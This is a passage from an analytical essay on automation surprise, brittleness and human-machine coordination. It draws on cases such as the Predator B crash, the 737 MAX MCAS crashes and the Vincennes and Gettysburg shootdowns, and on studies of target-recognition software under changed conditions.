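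A change of console also caused the loss of a Predator B drone near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006. US Customs and Border Protection was using the drone to patrol the border at night. Its ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. The same lever had a different function on each:

| Lever position | On the console flying the drone | On the console running the camera |
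|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Shuts off the fuel | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

When the pilot's console froze, he transferred control of the drone to the camera console. The checklist required him to move the camera console's lever forward first, but he didn't. Camera operators usually left that lever in the middle, and the transfer shut off the fuel.

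The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) notes that the second console did not normally show engine data on its main display, that another screen mixed engine warnings with many others, and that every fault set off the same tone. The pilot could not easily tell whether this console had frozen too. He switched the drone to the automatic route meant for a lost radio link, but with its engine off it glided down and crashed within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the problem quickly.

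On 5 December 2001, a US Air Force controller on the ground north of Kandahar used a satellite-navigation receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position. *Friendly fire deaths traced to dead battery* (2002) reports that he then changed the battery, not realising that the receiver would restart showing its own location. He passed the receiver's coordinates to a B-52 bomber. The 2,000-pound bomb hit a command post where American troops were working with Afghan allies. It killed three Americans and, according to an official summary, *Defense Department Report, December 5*, five Afghan fighters.

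The controller would have had difficulty spotting the error from the coordinates. If the target was two kilometres away, its latitude and longitude would each have differed from his own by no more than about two hundredths of a degree. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002) adds that he had just converted the target's position from degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy aircraft to decimal degrees for the Air Force. Even correct numbers would therefore have looked different from the earlier ones. This explanation of the bombing is less certain than the other two, because it comes from a defence official's account to the press rather than a published investigation.

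| Accident | Hidden state | What the crew believed | Missing cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| *John S. McCain*, 2017 | The lee helm had control of the steering | The ship had lost its steering | A clear sign of which console was steering |
| Predator B, 2006 | The lever on the second console had shut off the fuel | The second console might also have frozen | A distinct warning of engine failure |
| Bombing near Kandahar, 2001 | The receiver was showing its own position | It was still showing the target's position | A warning that the coordinates had changed |

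A person was in the loop in all three cases. Near Kandahar, people chose the target, passed on its coordinates and dropped the bomb. A rule requiring human approval would not have helped, because the people approving the strike had the wrong coordinates. A high level of automation was not to blame either, since a receiver that displays a position would rank near the bottom of any scale of automation. The accidents show that operators can be "in the loop" without knowing what their system is doing, though three cases cannot show how common such errors are.

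### Inattention, or a breakdown between people and machines?

The US Navy concluded that the *McCain* collision resulted primarily from "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance", and that poor knowledge of the console was a major contributing factor. The NTSB found that the probable cause was a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. But it also listed the bridge team's "loss of situation awareness" as a contributing factor.

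Dekker and de Boer argue that using the terms "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" explains nothing and only blames the operator. They contrast two explanations of automation surprise.

One explanation, based on Parasuraman and Manzey's work on automation bias, is that people who trust reliable automation too much stop paying enough attention and lose situation awareness. Its proposed remedy is to make operators more resistant to complacency, mainly through training.

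The second, from Rankin, Woltjer and Field, treats surprise as a breakdown in how people and machines jointly make sense of events. A crew interprets each new cue using what it thinks the automation is doing, and is surprised when the cues no longer fit. The remedy is for crews to practise with ambiguous and conflicting information, and for designers to make automation that helps people understand how it works.

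De Boer and Dekker used their survey to test the two explanations. Of the 200 pilots, 180 described a recent surprise.

| Question | If inattention is the cause | If joint sense-making broke down | What pilots reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust in the automation fall? | Yes, considerably | Not necessarily | No change for 59%; a large fall for 9% |
| Who noticed the problem? | An alarm or a colleague | Often the pilot | The pilot, in 89% of cases |
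| What caused it? | Too much trust or poor situation awareness | Poor knowledge of the system | System malfunction in 63%; wrong input, 24%; poor knowledge, 19% |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the joint explanation fits better, but the survey supports this less strongly than they suggest. Pilots can report only the surprises they noticed, and someone who trusts a machine too much may not realise it. The most common cause pilots gave, system malfunction, fits neither explanation. De Boer and Dekker argue that aircraft systems seldom fail, so they reinterpret this answer as a lack of understanding. They therefore accept what pilots say about their trust but reject what pilots say about the cause.

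De Boer and Dekker also calculate their percentages from different totals. The 38 pilots who blamed too much trust account for 12 per cent of the 315 reasons pilots gave, but 21 per cent of the 180 surprises. The 63 per cent for malfunction is a share of surprises. If the 19 per cent for poor knowledge is too, then pilots blamed too much trust about as often as poor knowledge.

The cockpit experiment is better evidence for the joint explanation. Before the simulated flight began, Sarter and Woods asked pilots how they would abandon a take-off, so the pilots were neither tired nor distracted. Most still left out the autothrottle. Looking harder at the instruments would not have helped a pilot who did not know that the levers would move forward again. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, discusses an accident in which no training, written guidance or likely experience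 could have prepared the people involved for what the automation did.

A Coast Guard crew had made the same mistake in 2004, two years before Nogales. They switched positions while flying a very similar drone and accidentally cut off its fuel, but managed to restart the engine. When different people make the same mistake with similar equipment, replacing or retraining one of them is unlikely to be enough to prevent it.

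Attention and discipline still matter. The Nogales pilot would probably have kept his engine running if he had used the checklist, and his employer had let him fly without the instructor who was supposed to be present. The pilots who stared at a display without noticing that the guidance beam had gone may have been inattentive, or the display may have made the loss hard to see.

The explanation matters most when choosing a remedy. StrategyPage reported that after the 2001 bombing, the Pentagon said troops needed more training with their equipment. Training might help the next controller remember what the receiver does after a battery change, but a receiver that came back on with a blank screen, or prompted the controller to choose which position to show, would help even someone who had forgotten.

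Sarter and Woods recommend reducing the number of modes where possible, training people to apply their knowledge in realistic situations, and making mode changes easier to notice, perhaps through sound or touch. They are more cautious about software that blocks mistakes, because it usually has to infer what the user intends and may interrupt at the wrong time. The change proposed after Nogales would avoid this difficulty by preventing a transfer between consoles whenever their levers did not match, which a computer can check without knowing the pilot's intentions. But when the NTSB made its recommendations, it did not yet have the details it needed to judge whether the change would work.

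After the *McCain* collision, the Navy decided to replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones, starting in 2020. The Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers* reports that sailors said they preferred the physical ones. A sailor can see and feel the position of a physical throttle, so a mismatch between the two engines should be easier to notice. But physical throttles alone would not show a helmsman that another console had taken over the steering.

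## What happens when events fall outside what the automation was built for?

Automation can act on wrong information about its surroundings even when its operators know which mode it is in. For example, a working thermostat beside an open window in winter measures the cold draught and keeps heating a house that is already too warm.

Dekker and Woods, in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), call such automation **literal-minded**. It cannot detect whether its model of the world matches the actual world, so it does what would be right if the model were accurate. They trace the warning to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who gave it in 1950.

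### The edge of the competence envelope

A system's **competence envelope** is the range of situations it can handle well. The thermostat's envelope includes cold days and mild ones, but not a draught on its sensor. **Brittleness** is a sudden collapse of performance when events pass the edge of the envelope. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods describes that edge as a transition zone that can be sharp or blurred and can move over time. He argues that the people in charge easily become overconfident about where it lies.

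Woods notes in *Resilience is a Verb* that a system can be reliable and still be brittle. Suppose identification software is right 99 per cent of the time in clear air but only 40 per cent of the time in dust storms, and storms fill one day in 100. Its level of automation is the same in both conditions. Over a year the software is right about 98.4 per cent of the time, which would please a buyer who saw only that figure. But an enemy could wait for a storm, when the software is wrong more often than right.

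### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had given the aircraft new software, the manoeuvring characteristics augmentation system (MCAS), which pushed the nose down if it rose too far. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes the nose was at a normal angle, but false sensor readings indicated that it was rising dangerously, so MCAS pushed it down.

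MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, while the pilots pulled the nose up with the elevator, the hinged surface behind the stabiliser. Dekker and Woods report that MCAS countered each pilot input with twice the strength, and moved the stabiliser faster than the pilots could move it back with their electric switches. It could move the stabiliser for 10 seconds, stop, and start again 5 seconds later, for as long as the false reading lasted.

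The first crew, on a Lion Air flight, did not know that MCAS existed, because neither the manuals nor their training described it by name. Boeing had also delivered 80 per cent of the fleet without a working warning to show when the aircraft's angle sensors disagreed.

After that crash, a new procedure required pilots to turn off the electric controls for the stabiliser and move it with a hand wheel. The second crew, on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, could not recover that way. MCAS had put the aircraft into such a fast dive that they could not turn the wheel against the force of the air on the tail. The only option left was to turn the electric controls back on, which also turned MCAS back on.

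The loop terms do not classify MCAS well, because the same software fits different terms depending on the pilot. A pilot who knew about it and had time to cut it off was on the loop, while one who had never heard of it was, in effect, out of the loop.

A second sensor would probably have prevented both crashes, and engineers routinely compare several sensors before trusting one, so Boeing's defenders could call the reliance on a single sensor an ordinary design error. Dekker and Woods reply that organisations treat each such accident as a separate fault and so miss the general risk. Two crashes with one cause are weak evidence of how common that risk is, but Dekker and Woods are right that a second sensor would only have widened the range of conditions the automation could handle. If two sensors disagree, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which one, and ice can make both wrong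 together. Designers would still have to decide what the automation should do in those cases and what to show the crew.

Boeing did not have to answer those questions because it had left MCAS out of the aircraft's safety case, the documented argument that a design is safe. Engineers also counted only the control software as MCAS and treated the sensor as separate, which let many people say the automation had not failed.

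### Woods's theory of graceful extensibility

Woods argues that **graceful extensibility** helps systems survive at their limits. It is the ability to stretch performance past the competence envelope when surprised. After a major accident, for example, emergency department staff change how they work so they can treat far more patients than usual.

Woods published a full theory of this ability in 2018. *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (Surfing Complexity, 2020) states the theory's two starting assumptions in plain terms: resources are always finite, and change never stops. The theory applies them to "units", meaning anything that can adapt its behaviour, from one operator to an army.

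A unit reaches **saturation** when current demands use up all its capacity to respond. For example, a crew that can check 12 aircraft a minute and usually checks 8 has room for 4 more. At 12 it is saturated, and any further aircraft have to wait. Woods measures the risk of saturation by comparing a unit's remaining capacity with what it needs for current and coming events. A neighbouring battery can lower this crew's risk by taking over some of its aircraft, or raise it by passing on aircraft of its own.

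From the two assumptions Woods derives ten propositions, which he calls proto-theorems. The table paraphrases them and considers whether researchers could test each one.

| | Proposition | Can researchers test it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every unit has a limited capacity to adapt | Hardly; it nearly restates the first assumption |
| 2 | Events will keep going past those limits | Only if someone specifies how often |
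| 3 | Every unit risks saturation, so it needs some way to stretch | Yes; surprise some units that have reserves and some that do not |
| 4 | No unit can manage this risk alone | Hardly; a lone unit that copes may not have met its limit yet |
| 5 | Neighbouring units can widen or narrow a unit's room to act | Yes; vary the help that crews get in a simulator |
| 6 | Units pursuing their own goals change the pressures on others | Yes; change one crew's goals and measure another's workload |
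| 7 | Units perform differently near saturation, so they need a capacity for ordinary work and a capacity to stretch, and each constrains the other | Yes; raise the workload step by step |
| 8 | Every unit sees events from its own position, and no position is best | Hardly; there are too many positions to compare |
| 9 | Every viewpoint hides something, but comparing viewpoints helps | Yes; compare crews that have one view with crews that have two |
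| 10 | Units misjudge their own capacity and that of others | Yes; ask crews to predict their limits, then test them |

Woods also describes three ways units fail at the edge. In **decompensation**, trouble grows faster than a unit can respond. His lecture slides, *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, give the example of Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose software ran out of control for 45 minutes, turning 212 events into 4 million and losing the firm $484 million before anyone could catch up. Fire commanders face a similar danger. If they wait to call for more crews until they are certain they need them, the crews arrive too late, so commanders try to keep some crews in reserve.

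Units can also work at cross-purposes, as when two fire crews aim their hoses from opposite sides and drive the fire towards each other. They can get stuck in an outdated approach too. Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Managers under pressure to keep flying had discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits. Patriot crews had a related problem that year with engagement logic inherited from earlier plans.

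### How strong is the evidence for the theory?

Woods writes that the key evidence comes from case studies, including studies of intensive care, emergency departments and military surprise. These show in detail how people stretch failing systems, but they are much weaker evidence for general laws, because the researchers usually knew how each case had ended. An investigator who knows that a hospital coped will look for the reserves that helped it, and may not notice a hospital that had the same reserves and failed.

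Woods's more practical definition of brittleness is too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. If researchers infer a lack of graceful extensibility from the collapse itself, no case could prove the theory wrong. They could avoid this by measuring spare capacity in advance. For example, they could record how many more aircraft each of 20 crews could check, predict which crews would fall behind in a surprise exercise, and then run the exercise.

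The theory also gives no estimate of how often events will exceed a system's limits. Finite resources and constant change imply that this will eventually happen to any system, but it could happen next week or in 200 years, and a buyer needs to know which. Woods says that such events are not simply a matter of frequency, because they expose errors in the model people would use to estimate it. That is a good reason to distrust precise risk estimates, but it does not help an army decide how much to spend on reserves.

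The seventh proposition is the most useful for weapons, because it implies that work to improve ordinary performance can reduce the ability to stretch.

### Why a better system can fail harder at the edge

Suppose an army wants to run its batteries more efficiently and notices that its crews can check 12 aircraft a minute but usually have only 8. It cuts the crews until they can check 9. On an ordinary day nobody sees any difference, and the cost of each check falls. Then 12 aircraft a minute arrive for 10 minutes. The old crew would have checked them all, but the new one ends up 30 aircraft behind. If the neighbouring battery is also under attack and passes on another 2 aircraft a minute, the backlog reaches 50.

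Woods thinks managers often cut spare capacity without realising what they are giving up. Skilled people handle small surprises so smoothly that from a distance the work looks easy and the spare capacity looks like waste. The Defense Science Board also listed the balance between optimality and resilience among the trade-offs that designers of autonomous systems must manage.

Software can also become brittle because of how it is trained. Recognition software learns from example images to use whatever features best separate one type of target from another, and some of those features work only in those images. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that recognises targets in radar images, reports that models trained under standard conditions often do worse when the viewing angle, the target's configuration or the sensor's settings change. One reason is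 that correlations in the training data may not hold elsewhere.

Better performance inside the envelope does not always reduce the ability to stretch beyond it, however. If the army had bought faster displays instead of cutting its crews, it could have improved both. The trade-off is most likely when both draw on the same limited resource, such as staff, time or training data.

### Decoys, jamming and unfamiliar targets

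An enemy can deliberately create conditions that a weapon's automation wasn't built for. Suppose a battery has 16 missiles ready, and its software fires two at every object whose radar track matches that of a ballistic missile. The battery would fire all 16 at eight convincing decoys. The software would have applied its rules correctly each time, as MCAS did.

Jamming can block a friendly aircraft's reply to an electronic query. If the software counts silence as evidence of hostility, it is then more likely to label the aircraft "hostile". An operator who knew about the jamming could discount the silence, but the software could do so only if its designers had planned for jamming and built in a way to detect it.

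*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes four ways conditions can differ from a system's training conditions. The examples here apply them to target identification.

| What changes | Technical name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs look different, but the task is the same | Covariate shift | Netting covers a type of vehicle that appeared uncovered in every training image |
| The mix of cases changes | Label shift | Half the aircraft in the training data were hostile, but almost none near the battery are |
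| The right answer changes | Concept drift | An ally buys a type of aircraft that only the enemy used to fly |
| An opponent chooses the inputs | Adversarial shift | Decoys imitate the radar track of a missile |

A change in the mix of cases is easy to overlook because the software's error rates stay the same. Suppose the software recognises 95 per cent of hostile aircraft and wrongly labels 5 per cent of friendly ones "hostile". If half of all aircraft are hostile, 95 per cent of its "hostile" labels are correct, but if only one aircraft in 100 is hostile, the figure falls to 16 per cent. A crew that trusts the label as before will then mostly be firing at friendly aircraft.

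Armed forces seldom publish how their weapons perform against decoys or jamming, but researchers have measured how changed conditions affect image recognition. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained software to find and name 15 types of military vehicle, then tested it on photographs of camouflaged vehicles. They tried to improve its performance by using image-editing AI to add camouflage to some of the training pictures. Scores are out of 100 and measure how well the software both locates vehicles and names them.

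| Training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, uncamouflaged vehicles only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| One quarter with artificial camouflage | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| One half, from an editor trained on real camouflage | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

The original software scored about 30 points lower on camouflaged vehicles than on uncamouflaged ones, even though most photographs were close-ups in which a person could clearly see the vehicle. Training with artificial images recovered 13 of those points without lowering the score on uncamouflaged vehicles. But the training mix that did best on foliage and netting did worse than another mix on multi-spectral camouflage, which the image editor could not imitate well. The software's score on multi-spectral camouflage may even have fallen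 below where it started, although the difference is small enough to be chance.

These results show how people can easily extend the range of conditions that software can handle once they know what to prepare for. Here, the researchers chose which kinds of camouflage to add. The results come from one detector, 360 original training images and 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles, so they do not show how a fielded weapon would perform.

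Accuracy can vary greatly with conditions even when nobody is trying to hide. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose image model on military vehicles in three public videos from Ukraine. It classified 81, 88 and 45 per cent correctly in the three videos, and the researchers attribute the variation to video quality. The whole set contained only 289 images, and the team had not trained the model for this task. But a buyer who had tested it only on the two better videos would have had no warning that its accuracy could drop to 45 per cent.

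More testing would help, but Alblas and colleagues point out that nobody can test every possible image. Testers therefore have to choose which conditions to include, and they often include few. *SULAND v2* (2026), which tests landmine-detection software, reports that only a few earlier studies had checked how such detectors perform in surroundings unlike their training images, such as new soil or different light.

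### Will better AI remove brittleness?

Woods has warned about brittleness since 1987, when many AI systems followed rules written by hand. A sceptic could reply that he is describing the limits of old technology. Modern AI learns from enormous amounts of data and copes with many situations that no programmer listed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI has reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of a programming contest for university teams.

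In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods argues that people have long dismissed brittleness by assuming the next advance would remove it, while systems have kept collapsing suddenly. His two examples are the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* and the 2021 failure of the Texas energy system. Neither was an AI failure, so they support his claim about organisations better than his claim about the next generation of software.

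Kelly and colleagues provide more direct evidence about current AI. They gave 18 models 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of the same task.

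Much of that drop follows from arithmetic, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with random errors, gets four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time. The tasks also overstate how often models fail at easy work, because Kelly and colleagues built them from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. When several tries were allowed, the top five models reached 100 per cent, so they were able to do the tasks, but not consistently.

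The study is useful as evidence that people cannot easily guess where a model's limits are. A supervisor who has seen a model solve a hard programming problem will naturally expect it to count mugs correctly, which would be a safe assumption about a human colleague. The errors are not quite brittleness in Woods's sense, since nothing unusual had pushed the models past a limit.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested current models on a separate set of 2,876 visual tasks that people find easy, and also found consistent weaknesses. These results matter for systems that identify targets from images, although many weapons use specialised software that neither study tested.

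Better AI should still mean fewer failures where surprises arise by chance. Brittleness is therefore not a reason to reject AI, just as Bainbridge's ironies were not a reason to reject automation.

This argument is weaker against an intelligent enemy, who can search for any remaining flaw and use it every time. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tested camouflage designed to defeat detection software. One detector's score fell from 99.5 to 38.2 per cent, even after the researchers placed the vehicles against new backgrounds with different weather and seasons. The test used edited pictures of a few vehicles, not vehicles in the field. An enemy would also have to find a pattern that worked against software it might never have seen, and the defender could retrain the software after noticing the trick. Until then, though, the detector's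 average accuracy would be a poor estimate of its accuracy against that enemy.

The sceptic has a stronger argument if AI learns to handle surprise itself. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* argues that narrow systems are brittle because they depend on people to adapt them. Future software might detect that its inputs had changed, gather new examples and retrain itself, or request help from another system. Woods could accept this, because he wants engineers to build graceful extensibility into automated systems instead of relying mainly on people to improvise, as they do today. His theory would still predict that such software has limits and would need help from other units when it reached them, but this prediction has not yet been confirmed.

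Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, argue that designers should leave a task to people until automation can do all of it with perfect reliability. Until then, the same sensors and software could give people better information. For example, a car could warn a driver about the distance to the vehicle ahead instead of controlling the speed. This would keep drivers in practice and spare them sudden handovers. But if Woods is right, automation will never be perfectly reliable, so designers who followed this rule would never fully automate a task.

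Young and Stanton allow an exception for tasks that need a faster response than people can give, and shooting down a ballistic missile is one of them. A commander who has to rely on automation can still prepare for its failure. The battery can keep some missiles back in case the first targets are decoys, and have a neighbouring unit with a different kind of sensor check what its own radar reports.

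## What does the picture of one person in a loop leave out?

A neighbouring unit that checks a battery's radar can prevent a mistake only if its warning reaches the person about to fire. The loop picture leaves out that warning because it includes only one operator, one machine and one decision. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* finds the same simplification in standard research models of automation, which assume one person working with one machine on a narrow task.

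Firing a weapon seldom involves only one person. When the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy jets in December 2024, at least ten parties were involved: the ship's captain and two of his officers, the watch commander and the fighter commander on the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*, the carrier's approach controllers, a radar aircraft, the two jets and a helicopter. Ten parties form 45 possible pairs, while the picture of one person in a loop has only one pair. Most of the 45 never need to talk, but communication between several of them could have prevented the shots.

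Operations with allies involve even more parties. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

### What people need in order to work together

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, describe what coordination requires. They define **joint activity** as an extended set of actions by people who are coordinating with each other, and give it four requirements:

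- **A basic compact.** The parties agree, usually without saying so, to work towards shared goals and to warn the others if they are about to drop out.
- **Mutual predictability.** Each party can anticipate what the others will do. Skilled teams learn this through long practice together, and organisations with high staff turnover rely on written procedures instead.
- **Mutual directability.** Each party can change what the others are doing when conditions change.
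- **Common ground.** The parties share enough knowledge and assumptions to understand each other's messages, and repair misunderstandings when they notice them.

Common ground takes continual work. During one US Army exercise, an important event appeared on a large display that the whole brigade staff shared. The commander could not tell from the display or any other equipment whether a particular officer had noticed the event, so he phoned the officer to check.

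Klein and his co-authors then asked what a machine would have to do to take part in such work. The table groups their ten challenges by purpose, keeps the paper's numbering, and adds examples from air defence.

| Purpose | What the machine has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the work | Accept the team's goals and signal when it cannot do its part (1); renegotiate goals (7); treat plans as open to revision (8) | Identification software warns every crew using its labels that one of its inputs has failed |
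| Understand and be understood | Model what others intend and whether they are in trouble (2); be predictable (3); reveal its own state and intentions (5); interpret others' signals (6) | It shows that it will soon change a label, and why |
| Accept redirection | Let people change its limits while it runs (4) | A crew bars it from labelling anything "hostile" in one corridor |
| Use attention and effort well | Help direct attention to what matters (9); keep the cost of coordinating down (10) | It raises one doubtful track rather than 50 routine ones |

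Some of these are hard to achieve together. A machine that adapts to its operator becomes less predictable, and a machine that reports everything it is doing uses up the operator's attention. Simple alarms do not solve this problem. When ice builds up on a wing, an autopilot can compensate without the crew noticing until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew then has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. An alarm with a fixed threshold will usually go off too early and become a nuisance, or go off too late to help.

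The paper offers examples and argument, not experiments, so it does not show how much better a team would perform if its machines met all ten challenges. It is also more than 20 years old. Its authors thought no machine then foreseeable could fully enter into a basic compact, and today's AI can at least discuss goals and plans in ordinary language. But an AI that discusses a plan fluently may still fail to notice when its operator has misread a screen.

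### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

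Fogarty's findings differed sharply from what the crew remembered and from what Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public. The table combines comparisons from the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* and Snopes.

| | What the inquiry found | The mistaken account |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 10,000 feet and climbing | 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving (Crowe) |
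| Speed | 400 to 475 mph | More than 500 mph (Crowe) |
| Route | Inside the civilian air corridor | Outside it (Crowe) |
| Reply to electronic query | Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use | Mode II, a military code (crew) |

No console on the ship showed a Mode II reply from the airliner. The ship's own tapes recorded a steady climb on a normal commercial route, according to AeroXplorer's *Remembering Iran Air Flight 655*. The shared system therefore held better information than the people using it, and the mistaken account appeared in the Pentagon's first public statement, presumably through reports from the ship.

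The failure went beyond disbelieving the machine's correct data, because a Mode III reply does not prove that an aircraft is civilian. Somebody had to combine the reply with the climb and the route, and there was little time to do it. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:17 and the ship began issuing warnings at 10:19, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

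Coordination with the airliner failed too. The *Vincennes* called it four times on a military emergency frequency and three times on a civilian one, but never on the air traffic control frequencies, where the airliner's pilots were most likely to respond. The ship's crew took the pilots' silence as hostile. Even if the pilots heard a call on the civilian emergency frequency, they may not have realised it was for them, because the crew thought they were warning a fighter.

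The inquiry declined to blame the captain and crew, and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly near the fighting. Many later studies focused on how stress affects decisions. A 1992 thesis, whose abstract appears in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988*, examined organisational and contextual factors. The two approaches are compatible, since stress could explain why someone misread a console, and the crew's organisation could explain why nobody corrected the mistake.

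### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

The *Gettysburg* belonged to the same class as the *Vincennes* and carried a later version of the same Aegis combat system. In the Red Sea it led the air and missile defence of the *Truman*'s strike group, while a commander on the carrier controlled the defending fighters. Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, calls this division small but crucial. The group operated by "command by negation", under which subordinates act on their own judgement unless a superior overrules them.

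On 21 December 2024 the group attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles. That night two F/A-18s returned from a refuelling mission and prepared to land on the carrier. The *Gettysburg* detected them at 23:23 GMT, mistook them for anti-ship missiles and had fired at both by 23:26. The crew of the lead jet ejected before a missile destroyed it. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

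The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later. Accounts of it in Shukla, Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* let readers compare what people at different stations knew.

| Station | What people there knew or believed | Where coordination failed |
|---|---|---|
| *Gettysburg*'s combat centre | Two unknown contacts were approaching; observers thought all friendly aircraft had landed | Nobody on watch knew that the electronic identification system was faulty |
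| Carrier's approach control | The lead jet had checked in to land | Its identity did not reach, or did not affect, the decision to fire |
| Strike group staff on the carrier | A military lawyer saw friendly markings on a track labelled as a missile; someone called "Stop shooting at us" on the radio | The watch commander gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes |
| Lead jet | The crew saw the launch and assumed the target was a drone or cruise missile | They realised that they were the target only when the missile turned towards them |
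| *Gettysburg*'s helicopter | It was approaching the ship to land | Nobody told its crew about the engagement |

The identification system had averaged 11 faults a day over the previous week, according to the watch officer's logbook. It failed and had to restart five times in the last five hours, and nobody reported this to the strike group. The ship's data link with other units had also been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had kept its radar coverage reduced until shortly before it fired, to protect the helicopter, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

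Several sources of information give less protection when they can all fail together. Suppose five people each have a fact that would stop a shot, and each has a 30 per cent chance of getting it to the captain in time. If their chances are independent, all five fail about 17 per cent of the time. Now suppose all five rely on the same radio circuit, which is too busy to use half the time, and each has an independent 60 per cent chance when it is clear. Each person still succeeds 30 per cent of the time, but all five fail about 51 per cent of the time.

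The ship and the carrier had also had little chance to become predictable to each other, because they had operated together on only seven of the previous 45 days. Written procedures might have made up for this, as Klein and colleagues suggest, but the *Gettysburg*'s crew had only a couple of printed slides from the strike briefing. The slides left out the plan for defensive fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships would hand targets to each other. When the carrier gave some of the returning strike jets defensive duties, the captain was surprised enough to call his superiors.

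Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote that one operator on the *Gettysburg* had received a friendly reply from the jet before the radar reduction. Another had recognised its radar emissions, but apparently reported them by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. He also wrote that a woman on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it. Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy published its findings, so these details are less certain. But they fit the investigation's conclusion, quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, that people across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required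 to prevent the incident".

The record of the identification system's faults stayed in a logbook on the ship and did not reach the people on watch. Had they known the system was unreliable, they could have treated a missing reply as uninformative and looked for other evidence. The broken equipment is also part of the explanation, since a working system would probably have saved the jet. The Navy later found that the software problem affected other ships as well.

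### What "a human was in the loop" fails to explain

A captain decided to fire in both cases, so each ship had a human in the loop. The same was presumably true when the strike group's ships correctly shot down Houthi missiles earlier that evening. If so, having a human in the loop cannot explain why some shots were right and others wrong.

The two accidents also suggest opposite lessons about trusting machines. The *Vincennes* crew would have done better to rely on the ship's data. The *Gettysburg* crew relied on systems that were not working properly, and investigators criticised them for over-reliance on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. A general instruction to trust the display more, or less, would have helped one crew and harmed the other. Both crews needed someone who could see that two pieces of information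 conflicted and make the captain stop.

The loop terms also apply differently to different people involved in the same shot. On the *Gettysburg*, the captain was in the loop because the ship could not fire without his decision. The strike group's staff were on the loop, since the shot would go ahead unless they stopped it, and the jets' crews were out of it. Patriot battalions and their batteries divided control in a similar way in 2003.

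Investigators said the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. By Shukla's timeline, the ship fired it about 40 seconds after the first, which left very little time to hear the report, realise the mistake and get an order through. The staff had the authority to intervene, but they may not have had a realistic chance to save the second jet after the first launch. They had a better chance earlier, when someone could have checked whether the *Gettysburg*'s identification system worked and whether its crew had the flight plan.

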